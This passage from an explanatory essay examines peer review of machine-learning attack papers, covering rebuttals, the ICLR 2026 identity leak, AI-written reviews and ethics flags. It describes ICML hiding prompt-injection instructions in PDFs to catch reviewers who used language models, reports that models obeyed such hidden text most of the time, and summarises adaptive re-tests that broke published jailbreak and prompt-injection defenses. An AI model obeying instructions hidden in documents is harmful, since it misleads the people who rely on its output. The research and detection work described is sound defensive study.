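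Reviewers also rate their own confidence. At ICLR the average stayed at about 3.6 out of 5 from 2023 to 2025, so reviewers did not feel less qualified as the conference grew. Confident reviewers agree with each other somewhat more. The noise estimates by Arbuzov and colleagues imply that the assessments of two confident reviewers of the same paper had a correlation of about 0.27 in 2023, compared with 0.20 for two less confident reviewers. By 2025 these correlations had fallen to about 0.20 and 0.16. Arbuzov and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to papers becoming harder to tell apart, since reviewers of the same paper disagreed about as much as before.

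Each extra reviewer raises the chance of catching a fault, but expertise matters more than the number of reviewers. Suppose a paper compares two attacks but allows one more attempts, which raises its chance of success, and each ordinary reviewer independently has a 20% chance of noticing. Three such reviewers have a 49% chance of catching the fault, and adding a fourth raises this to 59%. Replacing one of the three with a specialist who has a 70% chance of noticing raises it from 49% to 81%, with no extra review. These probabilities are made up, but the specialist helps more than a fourth reviewer over a wide range of them.

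Extra reviews also take a lot of time. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that returning ICLR 2027 to the previous year's 3.9 reviews per paper would take another 50 working years. In their simulation, the share of accepted papers that rank in the top 32% by quality would rise only from 58.5% to 60.8%. An area chair handling an attack paper may do better to find one reviewer who has run such attacks than to add another who lacks that experience.

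### Choosing what to change

Suppose reviewers tell the detective-novel team that the comparison is unfair, the claim about "language models" is too broad, the threat model is vague, and the paper ignores misuse. The team can respond to all four complaints during the rebuttal, but reviewers can verify some responses much better than others.

| Response | What reviewers can check before the decision | What they have to trust |
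|---|---|---|
| Add a baseline | Whether it had the same requests, attempts and judge as the new attack | That the team ran it competently and reported every run |
| Narrow a claim | The exact new wording, if the reply quotes it | At NeurIPS and ICML, that this wording will appear in the final paper |
| Restate the threat model | Whether the experiments obey the new limits | That the team didn't choose the limits to suit its results |
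| Promise a discussion of misuse | Nothing, unless the reply includes the text | That the team will write it, and that any warning to a company took place |

The new baseline is the most valuable of the four and needs the most work. The team sends nine more plain questions for each novel, which raises the number of endings obtained from 5 to 18. The crossword clue still gets more, but its lead falls from 65 percentage points to 52. Reviewers can't rerun the test, but they can check that the figures are consistent. For example, the total for ten messages can't be lower than five, because the first message alone got five endings. A list of the novels whose endings each method obtained would let reviewers check more, and would fit easily into a reply.

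The team can quickly limit its claim to the one small model it tested and quote the new sentence in its reply. At ICLR, it can also upload the revised paper. Authors may hesitate because the narrower claim sounds less important, but a reviewer who objected to the broad claim has already discounted it.

A team that restates its threat model may be clarifying its original claim or narrowing it. If the team says its attacker gets ten messages, reviewers should look for experiments that used more. If an appendix describes a search with 30 messages per novel, the team has to rerun that experiment within the limit or describe it as a test of a stronger attacker.

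Reviewers should give a promise to discuss misuse very little credit, because making one takes almost no effort. The team can instead write the paragraph in its response, so that reviewers can object to its content. Even ICML's limit of 5,000 characters leaves room for about 800 words, and a specific paragraph on misuse takes little more than a hundred.

Attack papers carry an additional risk at ICLR, where the public can read replies as soon as authors post them. If a reviewer asks for proof that a jailbreak works and the authors reply with a successful prompt, that prompt immediately becomes public. ICLR's 2026 organizers asked authors to report very bad reviews in confidential messages to area chairs, and authors could share dangerous examples more safely in a similar private message.

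Authors often promise changes in their rebuttals, but they don't always make them. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to using AI in research, cites an audit of ICLR 2025 that counted an average of 11.8 commitments per paper in rebuttals. Authors left about a quarter of these, or roughly three per paper, unfulfilled in the final version. Missing experiments were among the most common failures. These figures cover all topics and describe papers that reached a final version. If a paper is rejected, no one at the conference checks whether the promised changes are made.

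Reviewers can avoid giving credit for promised results by scoring only what a reply contains. If a team has finished the baseline for 40 of its 100 novels, reviewers can count those 40 as evidence and treat the rest as planned work. If acceptance depends on the remaining 60, the area chair should say so in the decision.

### How scores move

*Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* provides the most detailed figures on how scores change after authors reply. OpenReview displays only the latest version of each score, so the researchers saved more than 74,000 reviews of ICLR 2024 and 2025 submissions when the reviews first came out, then compared the initial scores with the final ones. Their data cover every topic and include papers that authors later withdrew.

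In 2025, about 75% of ratings stayed the same, 23% rose and 1% fell. The most common changes were from 5 to 6, from 6 to 8 and from 3 to 5, on a scale where 6 meant slightly above the acceptance threshold. Because a few changed ratings can move a paper's average, 51% of papers ended with a higher average than they started with.

A higher average score helps a paper only if it rises more than other papers' averages do. Nearly 20% of the papers in the top 30% before the rebuttal were no longer there afterward. ICLR accepted a little over 30% of submissions in each year, so this is a rough estimate of how many accepted places went to different papers after the rebuttal. The real number could differ because area chairs did not decide by score alone.

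The reviewer's own starting score and the other reviewers' scores best predicted a change. Low scores tended to rise, particularly when the other reviewers liked the paper. Arbuzov and colleagues found the same pattern among papers that authors did not withdraw. In 2025, reviewers raised half of the ratings that were more than 2.5 points below the average of the paper's other reviews, but lowered only one in twenty of those at least 2.5 points above the others.

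The arguments authors choose for their rebuttals seem to matter less. *Insights* used a language model to label the strategies in each rebuttal for a sample of 4,000 papers. Clarifications backed by evidence were associated with rising scores, and vague defenses with unchanged ones. Promises of future work had hardly any association with rising scores. The estimates for all three strategies varied a good deal between repeated runs of the analysis, so their exact order of importance means little.

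### Did the rebuttal cause the acceptance?

ICLR 2025 accepted 55.7% of papers whose average score rose and only 7.8% of those whose average didn't change. The researchers warn against reading their results as causal, and their data suggest several explanations besides good rebuttals for this roughly sevenfold difference.

Before anyone replied, the papers whose average ratings later rose had started at 5.21, while those whose averages didn't change had started at 4.30. Many of the first group would have been accepted without a rebuttal. Authors also decide whether to reply, and they answered 96% of the reviews whose ratings later rose but only 66% of those whose ratings didn't change. An author who sees three low scores may give up and withdraw, and the paper then counts as one whose rebuttal failed.

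Reviewers also influence one another. According to their timestamps, many ratings changed within an hour of the reviews' release, mostly upward. Few authors could have replied that quickly, so the reviewers probably changed their ratings after reading the other reviews.

The decision on a paper may also influence its scores. An area chair who has decided to accept a paper may ask a lone critic to reconsider so that the scores match the decision. In 2023, among the ratings that Arbuzov and colleagues could pair, about 70 rose for every one that fell on accepted papers, compared with fewer than four for every one on rejected papers. The public records can't show whether the changes led to the decisions or followed them.

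Arbuzov and colleagues also tested whether the convergence of scores could be harmful. They simulated papers of known quality and changed the ratings the way real reviewers tend to, without giving the simulated reviewers new information. With the 2025 pattern of changes, the correlation between two reviewers' ratings of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.26. But the share of selected papers that belonged in the top 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7%, because about a third of the papers that moved into the selection belonged there, compared with half of those they displaced.

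By design, the simulation excludes the main benefit of a rebuttal. A real reply can correct a reviewer who overlooked a baseline in the appendix, or supply the ten-message test that the paper should have included. So the simulation shows that growing agreement is not evidence of better decisions, but it does not show that rebuttals make decisions worse.

The 2021 NeurIPS experiment provides similar evidence. Two independent committees scored the same papers, and their average scores had a correlation of 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 afterward. If discussion had mainly helped reviewers judge the papers more accurately, the two committees should have agreed noticeably more afterward.

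A proper test would withhold the authors' reply from reviewers and area chairs until after the decision, for a randomly chosen set of papers. Even a small trial would reveal more about the effect of rebuttals than analyzing another 74,000 reviews. Authors would strongly object, and the conference would have to make up for any rejections the trial caused, perhaps by accepting any paper that reviewers favored once they had read the reply.

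### The identity leak at ICLR 2026

ICLR accidentally came close to running such an experiment. On 27 November 2025, midway through the discussion period, its organizers learned of a bug in OpenReview that exposed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. ICLR reported that people had already collected the details of more than 10,000 papers, or 45% of the conference's papers. Someone then posted public comments naming the reviewers of 600 papers. Outsiders harassed reviewers and offered them bribes, and some authors and reviewers appeared to be trying to collude.

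The organizers froze the discussion and gave every paper a new area chair, so that nobody would know whom to pressure. They also restored the text and scores of all reviews from the start of the discussion, because people might have been exploiting the bug since 11 November. The new area chairs read the original reviews, the authors' replies and any discussion that had taken place. ICLR asked them to infer how each case would have ended if the discussion had continued normally.

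Afterward, ICLR found that the relationship between reviewers' opinions and acceptance was similar to that in earlier years. This suggests that area chairs can reach reasonable decisions without updated scores. Rebuttals may still have mattered, because the area chairs read them, and a persuasive new baseline could have changed a decision without changing the ratings.

The reset also provides no measure of the effect of score changes, because it applied to every paper and left no comparison group. The conference also changed the area chairs, gave them more time and encouraged them to consult one another in groups of three. An overall trend can also stay the same while individual papers swap places.

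The reset's main benefit for research is a public record of initial ratings for a whole conference. But it also removed the later ratings, which would have shown which replies changed a reviewer's mind. So if ICLR accepted an attack paper in 2026 with low public scores, its reviewers may have come to think better of it. Even if somebody had saved the later ratings, one that rose in late November could reflect a good argument, pressure from other reviewers, or a threat.

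### Automated feedback for reviewers

A randomized trial at ICLR 2025 provides firmer evidence, though on a narrower question. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested whether comments from a language model could get reviewers to write better reviews (*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, 2025). The system looked for vague criticism, questions that the submission already answered, and unprofessional remarks. It was not supposed to suggest new criticisms.

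The researchers randomly divided papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews were eligible for feedback. About an hour after a reviewer submitted an eligible review, five linked copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet drafted comments, combined them, removed trivial ones and put the rest into a standard format. Automated tests then blocked comments that, for example, just repeated the review. Only the reviewer and the program chairs could see the feedback, and reviewers could ignore it.

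Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of reviews in the control group. The feedback group excludes reviews that the system rated as already good enough, so the comparison isn't perfectly random. Of all the reviews selected for feedback, reviewers revised at least 22.4%, still more than twice the control rate.

The effects on the text were modest. Selection for feedback added an average of 14 words to a review. Authors' replies were 6% longer, and reviewers' answers to them were 5.5% longer. ICLR accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

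Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. Thakkar and colleagues had picked reviews whose authors followed most of the advice, so the result reflects the most receptive reviewers. The revised reviews were also longer, which can make a review look better than it is.

In one exchange, a reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, Meta's family of language models. After the system flagged that the paper already had results for Llama 2-7B, the reviewer asked about Llama 3 on a particular dataset instead. The new question is clearer, and the authors don't have to point to results already in the paper. But answering it requires another experiment, and nobody checked whether that experiment was worth running.

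For attack papers, this kind of feedback could lead a reviewer to replace "weak baselines" with a request for a particular comparison. It only works on criticisms already in the review, so it won't help a reviewer who never noticed the unequal number of attempts. Thakkar and colleagues did not measure whether reviewers found more real faults.

### How many reviews does AI write?

Many reviewers now use language models without being part of any trial. The best-known estimate comes from *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025). Pangram, which sells software that detects AI-written text, sorted the ICLR 2026 reviews into five groups, from fully human to fully AI-generated. It put 15,899 in the last group and found some AI involvement in more than half of all reviews. As a check, Emi ran the same detector on reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, and it classified none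 as fully AI-generated.

That check doesn't cover reviewers who write their own reviews and have a language model improve the English, which ICLR allowed. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, had language models polish human reviews from 2017 and earlier. Pangram labeled 3.1% of the polished reviews as AI-written, compared with 98.3% of reviews that a model had written without human input.

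These error rates allow a rough correction. Let a be the true share of AI-written reviews, and assume that reviewers polished all the others with AI. Then

0.983a + 0.031(1 − a) = 0.21

which gives a ≈ 0.19. Mistakes about polished text would therefore reduce the estimate only slightly. A harder case is a reviewer who reads the paper, notes a few criticisms and has a model expand them into a full review. A detector may call this AI-written, although the judgment came from a person. Saha and colleagues think the 21% probably includes reviews with only partial AI involvement, and no one knows how many.

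They also warn that a model asked to polish a draft review may add new points if the reviewer also uploads the paper or doesn't tell the model to preserve the content. Authors could then spend part of their rebuttal answering criticisms that no reviewer made.

ICLR ran two AI-text detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews both had labeled as entirely AI-written, but it left the final judgment to people. Reviewers who posted false claims or invented references risked rejection of their own submissions.

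ICML 2026, by contrast, held some reviewers to a complete ban on language models, which they had agreed to in advance. According to *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, the organizers enforced the ban by hiding instructions in each PDF. These told any language model that read the file to include two phrases in its review, drawn at random from a list of 170,000. This is prompt injection, which ICML forbids authors to use on reviewers. A review that contained both phrases had almost certainly come from a model, and a person checked each case.

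The organizers caught 795 reviews by 506 people. Of these, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, meaning authors who had to review in return for submitting, and ICML desk-rejected the 497 papers linked to them. The rejections were unrelated to the papers' quality, so an excellent attack paper could have been rejected because one of its authors put a paper they were reviewing into a chatbot.

Hidden phrases catch only careless reviewers, since anyone who rewrites the model's answer will probably remove them. Kim and colleagues, who worked with the organizers, used two other methods to measure how many people broke the same ban.

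| Measure of AI use under ICML's ban | Result |
|---|---|
| Reviews containing both hidden phrases | About 1.5% |
| Surveyed reviewers who admitted using a language model | 22.5% |
| Sampled reviews that Pangram classified as AI-written or mixed | 47.8% |

The survey was anonymous, but it excluded people whom the organizers had caught, and honest reviewers may have been more willing to answer. Pangram's figure includes reviews that people only polished with AI, which also broke the ban. The true share of reviews with some AI involvement is probably well above the survey's figure, but it's unclear how many of those reviewers relied on a model to identify the paper's flaws.

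### What AI does to technical scrutiny

Emi found that AI-written reviews were longer than human ones and gave higher scores, and concluded that the reviewers had let AI judge the papers as well as write the reviews. That may be true of many, but reviewers who rely on AI could also be more lenient for other reasons. For instance, they may know less about the subject and hesitate to give a low score.

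ICML ran an experiment that avoids this problem. Kim and colleagues randomly placed 1,686 papers under the ban and compared them with 15,191 whose reviewers could use a language model to understand the paper and polish the review. All these papers came from submitters who had said they would accept either policy. ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of the others. Their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32, respectively, on the six-point scale.

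The experiment tested the effect of the rules rather than of AI-written reviews, since many reviewers ignored the ban and many under the looser policy wrote without AI. In Pangram's samples, people had written 58.8% of the reviews for papers moved to the ban and 37.0% for the comparison group, a gap of 22 points. The data are consistent with the looser policy having raised scores by 0.05 points. If the extra AI use caused all of that increase, each additional AI-assisted review would have scored about 0.23 points higher (0.05 ÷ 0.22). AI use may therefore raise scores slightly, but an average increase of a full point is very unlikely.

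Reviews under the looser policy were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them slightly higher. Length seems to explain part of the difference in ratings. In an earlier experiment that Kim and colleagues cite, evaluators rated reviews higher when researchers had padded them without adding information.

None of these measures shows whether a reviewer caught a real fault. Two reviews could give the detective-novel paper a 3, one because it gave the attacks unequal numbers of messages and the other because it tested only one model. The average score and the decision would be the same, but only the first review would lead the team to fix the comparison. To measure scrutiny, researchers could plant known faults in attack papers, such as a missing attempt budget or a judge that counts refusals as successes, and record which reviewers find them. Human reviewers might provide a low baseline, since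 only one in 79 caught the planted flaw in the earlier test. In the same work, GPT-4 could identify some flaws.

Emi's impression is that AI-written reviews tend to ask for more of what a paper already has, such as a larger test set or more variations of an experiment. If that's right, these reviews will ask an attack paper to test more models and prompts and miss an unfair comparison. But human reviewers make the same requests, as they did for the red-teaming paper by Li and colleagues, and current models may be better at reviewing than the ones that wrote the 2025 reviews.

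Unlike most other papers, attack papers often print text written to make a language model misbehave. In ICML's tests before the submission deadline, most models followed the instructions hidden in a PDF more than 80% of the time. A model reviewing a jailbreak paper might therefore obey one of the printed examples, or refuse to discuss the paper because of them, even though its authors never meant to influence the review. How often this happens is unknown, and a reviewer who pastes the model's answer without reading the paper would have no way to notice.

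## Resubmitting papers and correcting published ones

When a conference rejects an attack paper, the authors can submit it to another, where reviewers usually don't know about the earlier objections. The authors then decide which criticisms to act on. The best evidence of what they do comes from papers that ICLR reviewers flagged for ethics review.

### What authors change after a flag

Nishi and colleagues collected 47,893 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2026 and found ethics flags on 2,498 of them. Of the flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. They searched an index of scholarly work for later versions of these papers, allowing for new titles and coauthors, and read the 601 best matches by hand. They were confident that 446 were the same project as the original submission. For each one, they found the flagged concern in the original review and compared the relevant parts of the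 two versions.

| What changed in the later version | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 | 48.7% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34.3% |
| Procedures and methods | 57 | 12.8% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3.1% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1.1% |

Methods include the data, models and experiments, and procedures include consent, access to data and what the authors release. Authors changed one or both in 76 papers (17%). For example, they added safety tests, obtained approval from an ethics board, removed identifying details or restricted access to their data.

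Flags rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026, mostly because the conference grew. ICLR received 3,422 submissions in 2022, according to *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), and Arbuzov and colleagues count 18,791 reviewed papers in 2026. The share of papers with a flag therefore rose from about 3.1% to 5.9%.

### Concessions that disappear

In the 25 review histories that Nishi and colleagues read, authors often answered the ethical criticism at length and conceded part of it, but left those concessions out of the next version. They had a clear reason to omit them, because after a rejection the reviewer who raised the concern has no further say, and another committee will probably not raise it.

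The researchers don't report how many of the 25 papers followed this pattern, and they chose the cases for variety: 11 with apparent changes to the research, eight with none, and six where the practice in question was already in place. The histories therefore show that some authors drop concessions, but can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

Only three of the 25 authors invited to an interview replied. One said that peer review serves "mostly to filter out papers", and that revisions had mostly meant adding tables and metrics. Another compared review to a coin flip, and had rewritten the abstract and introduction but left the methods and results essentially unchanged. The third called review an editorial process and had cut the disputed part of the paper, but the team also recruited 5,000 people to relabel its data. An author who thinks of review as editing may therefore still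 do a lot of new work after it.

Authors break other kinds of promises too. *Commitment Checklist* (Chen and Gurevych, 2026) audited ICLR 2025 rebuttals and found about a quarter of commitments unfulfilled. Missing experiments or comparisons made up 28% of the broken promises, and missing discussion or limitations made up 16%. Some authors may have run out of time or tried an experiment and got nothing useful from it. The language models that checked the promises were only about 75% accurate, so their mistakes could account for much of the unfulfilled quarter. The audit also covered 7,192 papers, nearly twice as many as ICLR accepted that year, so it doesn't isolate what authors do after acceptance.

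### How much influence did the flags have?

The 17% figure could overstate or understate the effect of ethics flags. It may overstate it because authors revise rejected papers for many reasons, and some would have added a safety test without a flag. The study has no comparison group, but researchers could build one from rejected papers on similar subjects in which no reviewer raised an ethical concern, and count how often authors changed their data access, release plans or safety tests. With 446 papers in each group, a difference between 17% and 10% would be about three standard errors, so a study of this size could detect it.

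The figure may be too low because it leaves out projects that authors abandoned. The researchers found later versions of 24% of the flagged papers that were rejected or withdrawn, while *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* found later versions of 28.8% of all the papers that ICLR did not accept between 2017 and 2025. At that rate, about 535 flagged papers would have reappeared instead of 446. If flags led authors to abandon all 89 missing papers, that would be a larger effect than the 76 changes. The effect was probably smaller than that, because 44% of the flags date from 2026, which left little time for those papers to reappear, and the two studies searched in different ways. Still, if a reviewer convinced a team to shelve a jailbreak because it was too dangerous to publish, the data would not show that ethics review had worked.

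Some flags are also mistaken. At NeurIPS in 2021, both ethics reviewers found no issue in about 35% of the flagged papers they assessed together. If the same share of these 446 flags was mistaken, and authors rightly ignored those flags, the 76 changes would come from the other 290 papers, or 26% of them.

Sometimes a paper only needs better wording. If the detective-novel team had warned the publisher but forgotten to say so in the paper, adding one sentence would fully answer a flag about disclosure. The study would count that sentence as a change in wording, just as it would count an empty paragraph about malicious actors. Preprints are another possible source of error. The researchers don't explain how they excluded versions posted before the reviews came out, which would show no change regardless of what the authors did later.

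About three-quarters of authors left the flagged research unchanged, even with a generous allowance for mistaken flags. That result covers every topic at ICLR, and the study doesn't report attack papers separately. Only six of the 25 histories concerned privacy, security and safety.

### Telling the next conference about a flag

Nishi and colleagues want conferences to require authors to disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit. Authors would confidentially state the type of concern and whether they had changed the research or disputed the criticism. An independent ethics reviewer would then assess the concern. The ordinary reviewers and area chair would not see the earlier review, its scores or the name of the conference. The new conference would not have to follow the earlier verdict.

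Conferences have tried broader rules before. In 2020, NeurIPS required authors to declare what they had changed in previously rejected papers, and IJCAI, another AI conference, required them to attach the earlier reviews for the new reviewers. Many authors dislike such rules. In *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review*, 41% of respondents ranked prejudice against resubmissions as the most important of five possible effects of fully open reviewing.

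A randomized trial suggests that reviewers score a paper lower when they are told it was rejected before. Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *Prior and Prejudice*, recruited 133 novice reviewers, mostly students and recent graduates of leading US universities, who each reviewed one of 19 papers as a tryout for ICML's reviewer pool. The researchers told a randomly chosen group that a similar conference had already rejected the paper. These reviewers scored it 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale than the others (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.30).

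Experienced reviewers may react less strongly. But every ICML 2020 submission had at least one comparably junior reviewer, and if one reviewer in four takes off 0.78 points, the average falls by about 0.2, which could get a borderline paper rejected. An earlier rejection also seems to be a poor guide to quality. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020) found that papers online for over three months before the ICLR deadline, many of them probably rejected elsewhere, had higher acceptance rates than newer ones in each of four years. That comparison is loose because authors who post early may differ in other ways.

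Nishi and colleagues propose hiding the flag from ordinary reviewers, which should avoid most of this prejudice. But the ethics reviewer would still know that somebody had objected, and might look harder for a problem. Flags are unreliable, so one reviewer's mistake could affect how a paper is reviewed at several later conferences.

The rule would also add to ethics reviewers' workload. About 74% of flagged papers at ICLR are rejected or withdrawn, or roughly 820 papers from the 2026 cycle. If authors resubmitted all of them and each ethics reviewer took five, the next conferences would need 164 ethics reviewers just for ICLR's old flags. Dishonest authors could avoid the rule by saying nothing. A conference could check a suspected omission against ICLR's public reviews, but not against the reviews that NeurIPS and ICML keep private.

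A narrower rule could cover only flags that an ethics reviewer upheld. Fewer mistaken flags would spread, and authors would have less to explain. But a conference may never assess the ethics of a paper it rejects for other reasons, so the rule could miss a dangerous attack in a badly written paper.

Disclosing earlier reviews of attack papers would work best for questions of fact. If an earlier reviewer asked whether the product's owner knew about the attack, reviewers at the next conference could ask when the author reported it. They wouldn't need to trust the earlier reviewer's judgment, and an author who had reported the attack could answer in a line.

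### Starting ethics review earlier

The same researchers propose requiring authors to complete an early ethics submission before they can submit a full paper. By the time reviewers see a paper, its authors have usually collected the data and run the experiments, so the text is the easiest thing left to change. The chairs of NAACL's ethics review had also wanted to start the review earlier.

Applying the requirement to every paper would take a lot of time. ICLR 2027 had 40,458 papers with public ratings, and an early check of only ten minutes per paper would take about 6,700 hours. Most of the papers would raise no ethical question. A conference could limit the requirement to studies that involve people, sensitive data or attacks on live products, but authors would then have to recognize that their own work qualified.

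Red teaming is also hard to describe in advance, because the team doesn't know which attacks will work. An early reviewer could judge whether the team should test a live chatbot and how it plans to report its findings, but not whether the successful prompts are safe to publish. Somebody would have to decide that later, so early review would add a step without replacing the existing one. Authors may also hesitate to reveal an idea to possible competitors months before they can publish it.

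Nishi and colleagues did not test either proposal. A conference could give early review to a random half of the volunteers who plan to attack live products, then compare how many in each group warned the products' owners before submitting.

### Defenses that failed after acceptance

Some errors are discovered only after a conference has accepted a paper. These errors are most clearly documented for defenses, because a researcher who doubts a defense can try to break it. Many attack papers therefore also correct earlier work.

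In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested defenses against altered images that ICLR had accepted that year. They tested all nine that claimed to resist an attacker with full access to the model but offered no mathematical guarantee. Six failed completely and one partly. They kept to the threat model each paper had chosen, so the failures could not be dismissed as the result of attacks the defenses were never meant to resist.

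The next large re-test covered all three conferences. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives the full account of the 13 broken defenses behind Carlini's complaint about a shortage of qualified reviewers. Most of the 13 did not improve robustness at all. The researchers chose defenses that covered different ideas and reported the result for every one they chose. They contacted each defense's authors beforehand. All but one team agreed that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply to the first message.

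Testing had apparently improved in the meantime. Tramèr and colleagues put the share of defenses tested against an attack designed for them at close to zero in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Authors had learned to include the test that reviewers expected, but they often reused an attack built for an earlier defense. A reviewer who checked only that the test was there would have missed the reuse.

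Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern with language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*, which re-tested 12 recent defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses. The researchers checked the successes by hand to make sure the attacks had not just fooled the automated judge. They blame evaluations that rely on fixed lists of old prompts or on generic attacks with small computing budgets, and consider current practice worse than it was for image defenses a decade ago.

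They deliberately gave their attackers a lot of computing power, so their results don't show that an ordinary user could break these defenses. A defense that makes attacks slow and expensive may still be worth having, provided its authors claim no more than that. Carlini is an author of all three re-tests, so much of this evidence comes from a small group of specialists, though other researchers can check the published code for the first two.

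In 2026 the results have been more mixed. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) found another published jailbreak defense weaker than reported. But *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a defense that controls an AI agent's actions from outside the model, and found that adapting attacks to it did not make them more successful. They succeeded 4.2% of the time before adaptation and 2.6% after. The study is small and preliminary, so a stronger attack may still defeat the defense.

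None of these counts is an error rate for attack papers. Attack papers usually err in the opposite direction, by making an attack look stronger than it is.

### Trying to correct an accepted paper

A published error may go uncorrected even after someone finds it. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) describes a defense paper, accepted by a leading security conference, that reported mathematically impossible results. A reviewer could have caught the error without running any code. The defense paper claimed over 60% accuracy at recognizing ten handwritten digits when an attacker could change every pixel by half of its full range. Such an attacker can turn any picture into the same plain gray square, so no system can get more than 10% right.

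Carlini broke the defense by changing one line of its evaluation code. The authors then added a component the paper had not mentioned, and Carlini broke that too. They said they had another fix but did not provide it for more than six weeks, despite six emails and an appeal to the program chairs. When it arrived, it also failed. By then Carlini had published the criticism on a personal website, where readers of the original paper might never find it.

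### A track for refutations

In June 2025, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues proposed a more formal route in a position paper, *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*. They point out that journals can correct or retract an article, while the large machine-learning conferences have no editorial board to do so and generally leave corrections to the authors. They argue that better reviewing would not solve the problem, because reviewers are unpaid and have only a few weeks, while proving a paper wrong can take much longer.

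Critics can publish elsewhere, but few people may notice. One published critique of a well-known paper on altered images has about 2% as many citations as the original. In another case, a researcher found that a new training method had beaten a badly tuned baseline, but never wrote a paper about it because the field would not value one.

Under the proposal, critics would submit their work for peer review, and the conference would link accepted critiques to the original papers. Reviewers would check that a critique's evidence is sound and that the fault it identifies affects a central claim of an influential paper, and would reject complaints about minor details. They could also check whether the original authors had a chance to respond. Ordinary double-blind review may not work, since a critic's evidence can include a public exchange with those authors.

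Conferences already accept some important refutations without a special track, such as the 2018 re-test of ICLR-published defenses that appeared at ICML. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that such papers still have a harder time in review, because many reviewers don't care about the work being criticized and a few have ties to it. They acknowledge that their evidence is mostly anecdotal. A special track could also attract petty or hostile submissions, which they hope to limit through strict standards and a right of reply.

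Refutations can also be wrong. In one case they describe, critics reported that a defense against altered images was not robust, then found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims. If a conference had already linked the first version of the critique to the original paper, it would have spread the mistake. Inviting the original authors into the review would help prevent this, although they have reputations to protect and so are hardly neutral.

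A separate track for corrections would probably help more with correcting exaggerated attack results than with reporting broken defenses. Someone who breaks a defense has a new attack to publish, which reviewers can recognize as a contribution, but the main track offers little reward for a correction, such as showing that a famous jailbreak does no better than repeating the plain question.

NeurIPS published the proposal in its 2025 position paper track, but no conference appears to have created a track by that name. The closest equivalent is the new reproducibility track at NeurIPS, which holds its first presentations in Sydney between 6 and 13 December 2026. It covers much of what Schaeffer and colleagues want, but they would also accept critiques of results that reproduce but support a misleading conclusion, as unfair comparisons between two attacks often do.

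### Comparing a rejected paper with its successor

To see what review changed in a particular paper, a reader needs at least three versions of it. At ICLR, these are the original submission, the last revision before the decision, and the next public version. Comparing the first two shows what authors changed while reviewers could still raise their scores, and comparing the last two shows what they changed afterward. A preprint from before the reviews cannot show their effect, so the reader also needs the date of each version.

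The next step is to list every criticism in the reviews and every promise in the rebuttal, and to write down what would count as a real response to each. This is best done before opening the later version, since almost any edit can look like a response in hindsight. A real response to a criticism of the baselines might be a new experiment that gives each method the same number of attempts. For a criticism about disclosure, it might be the date of a report to the company.

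There are two ways to match criticisms with edits. *ARIES* (2023), a collection of reviews and revised papers, started from each criticism and looked for the passage that answered it. *Metag* (2026), a similar collection, first computed all the differences between two versions of a paper, then had people choose the ones that carried out each request. The second method suits this purpose better because it also reveals changes that nobody requested, which give some idea of how much the authors would have revised anyway.

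Suppose ICLR rejects the detective-novel paper and the team submits it elsewhere. The comparison might look like this:

| Criticism | Original submission | Last ICLR version | Next version | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attacks got unequal numbers of messages | One for the plain question, ten for the crossword clue | Ten for each | Ten for each | Review led to a fairer experiment |
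| The claim is too broad | "Language models" | "One small language model" | "Language models" | The team dropped its concession |
| The paper doesn't say whether the publisher knows | No mention | A promise to explain | A report dated before the first submission | Only the text changed, because the team had already warned the publisher |
| None | 100 novels | 100 novels | 200 novels | The team expanded the test on its own initiative |

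Two people should classify the changes separately and report how often they agree. They should check the numbers as well as the prose, because a team can rewrite its threat model without rerunning the experiment.

The explanations in the last column are guesses until someone asks the authors, who may have planned the fairer experiment before any reviewer requested it. Researchers can learn more by comparing many papers that received a particular criticism with similar papers that did not. Where two committees have reviewed the same submission, as at NeurIPS in 2021, researchers could count how often authors fixed faults that only one committee noticed, and compare that with how often authors fixed the same kind of fault in other papers where both committees missed it.
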